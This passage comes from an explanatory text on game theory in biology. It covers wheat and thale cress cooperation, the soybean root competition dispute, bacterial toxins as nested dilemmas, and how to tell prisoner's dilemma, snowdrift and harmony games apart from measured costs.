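|---|---|---|
| **Scepter yields** | R = 100 | S = 87 |
| **Halberd yields** | T = 84 | P = 72 |

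The wheat variety Scepter yields more than Halberd whether the neighbouring plant is Scepter or Halberd, so this is a harmony game. Breeders had made wheat less competitive, but also better at turning light into growth. A variety can therefore lose yield to a competitive neighbour and still yield more than that neighbour.

Wuest, Pires and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing plant group productivity through latent genetic variation for cooperation*, grew 98 lines of thale cress in pairs, with their own kind and with ten other lines, to separate competitiveness from general vigour. They found a genetic variant whose carriers grew 4% less than other lines in mixed pairs. But when 25 plants of one line shared a pot, carriers grew 15% more. This is the pattern of a prisoner's dilemma, but the two figures come from different densities, so they shouldn't be combined in one payoff matrix. About 18%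 of the lines in a wider collection carry the variant, perhaps because carriers are more resistant to a mildew. Carriers also grew less root relative to shoot, which suggests they saved resources below ground.

### A dispute over soybean roots

The best-known evidence of waste below ground comes from soybeans. In 2001, Gersani and colleagues compared plants that each had their own pot with pairs that shared two pots' worth of soil, keeping the amount of nutrients per plant the same. Plants with a neighbour grew 85% more root and produced 30% less seed.

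Critics objected that a plant in a shared pot can reach twice as much soil, and may grow more roots simply because it has more room. *No neighbour-induced increase in root growth of soybean and sunflower* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) therefore gave every plant its own 4.5-litre compartment. Some pots had a plastic film that separated the two plants completely, and others had a fine mesh that blocked roots but let water and nutrients through. Soybeans grew equally well in both, and sunflowers grew less beside the mesh.

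Cabal (2022), in *Root tragedy of the commons*, replies that the mesh removed the competition the experiment was meant to test. Two similar plants use up nutrients at about the same rate, so neither side has a surplus to flow across. Chen and colleagues had shown that nutrients can pass through the mesh, but admitted that slow diffusion might mean the plants only partly shared them. Their result is therefore good evidence that these soybeans don't respond to chemical signs of a neighbour, but weak evidence about competition for a shared supply.

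Cabal also defends the original design. In the model behind it, a plant's gain is

(u/x)H(x) − C(u),

where u is its own root density, x is the total, H is the total uptake and C is the cost of roots. Adding roots increases a plant's share u/x partly by reducing its neighbour's share. A plant with its own pot can't gain in this way, so Cabal treats its root density as the best density for a pair as well. The share u/x also makes the payoffs non-additive, like the factor z/Z in Frank's model of competing viruses.

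With Cabal's parameters, plants that share soil in pairs each grow 15% more root than is best for both. His formulas imply that this reduces each plant's net gain by only about 2%, although he reports a loss of about 31%. Neither figure is an estimate for soybeans. The measured loss of seed fits his account, but the experiment doesn't rule out that soybeans fill whatever space they have with roots, which could also have caused the loss.

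### Toxins that involve both dilemmas

Releasing a bacteriocin, a toxin that kills rival bacteria, can be cooperation in one dilemma and defection in the other. Suppose each release lowers the dying cell's payoff by 1, raises the payoff of its immune clonemates by 3 in total and lowers the payoff of a susceptible neighbouring clone by 4.

Between clones, releasing the toxin is defection. The attacking clone gains 3 − 1 = 2 and its victim loses 4. If each clone is susceptible to the other's toxin, each loses 2 when both attack and gets 0 when neither does. The payoffs are T = 2, R = 0, P = −2 and S = −4, which is a prisoner's dilemma of free-riders against parasites.

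Within a clone, releasing the toxin is altruism, because one cell gives up 1 to provide 3. An immune mutant that makes no toxin free-rides on its clonemates.

If such mutants spread, the clone releases less toxin and the neighbours recover. Defection in the dilemma within the clone restores the social good in the dilemma between clones. The altruism also requires victims, because the benefit of 3 comes from the space they occupied. Among immune cells alone, releasing the toxin would lose a cell for no benefit.

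Some bacteria also make less of these toxins when their population is sparse. Rankin and colleagues suggest that this kind of feedback could stop a conflict from destroying a social good entirely.

### Working out which game it is

Many aggressors pay both kinds of cost. A stag has to grow antlers every year, but risks injury only when another stag fights back. If k is the cost it always pays, the Hawk–Dove payoffs become T = V − k, R = V/2, P = V/2 − k − C/2 and S = 0. The game then depends on how these costs compare with V/2, the amount a Hawk takes from a Dove:

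| Condition | Game |
|---|---|
| k + C/2 < V/2 | Prisoner's dilemma, if either cost is above zero |
| k < V/2 < k + C/2 | Snowdrift |
| k > V/2 | Harmony, with Doves taking over |

A biologist can find out which condition holds by comparing aggressive and passive individuals, both beside passive partners and beside aggressive ones. The aggressor's advantage is V/2 − k beside a passive partner and V/2 − k − C/2 beside an aggressive one. If the two advantages are equal, all of the cost is fixed and the aggressor is a parasite. If the aggressor has an advantage beside a passive partner but a disadvantage beside an aggressive one, the game is a snowdrift game. Measuring only how much two aggressors lose is not enough, because a fixed cost and a cost of fighting can reduce P by the same amount.

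This test assumes that only the aggressor bears costs. If a gull has to watch for attackers, or a short plant grows extra leaves to cope with shade, the biologist has to measure the victim's costs too. For bacterial toxins, the biologist also has to choose whether to count payoffs for cells or for clones.

V can change even when the resource doesn't. Maynard Smith points out that an animal that wins food gains the energy the loser must spend to find a similar item, not the energy in the food itself. If other fish are easy to find, V is small and may be less than the loss from an injury, which makes the contest a snowdrift game. In a hard winter, V for the same fish could exceed that loss, and the same two gulls would be in a prisoner's dilemma.
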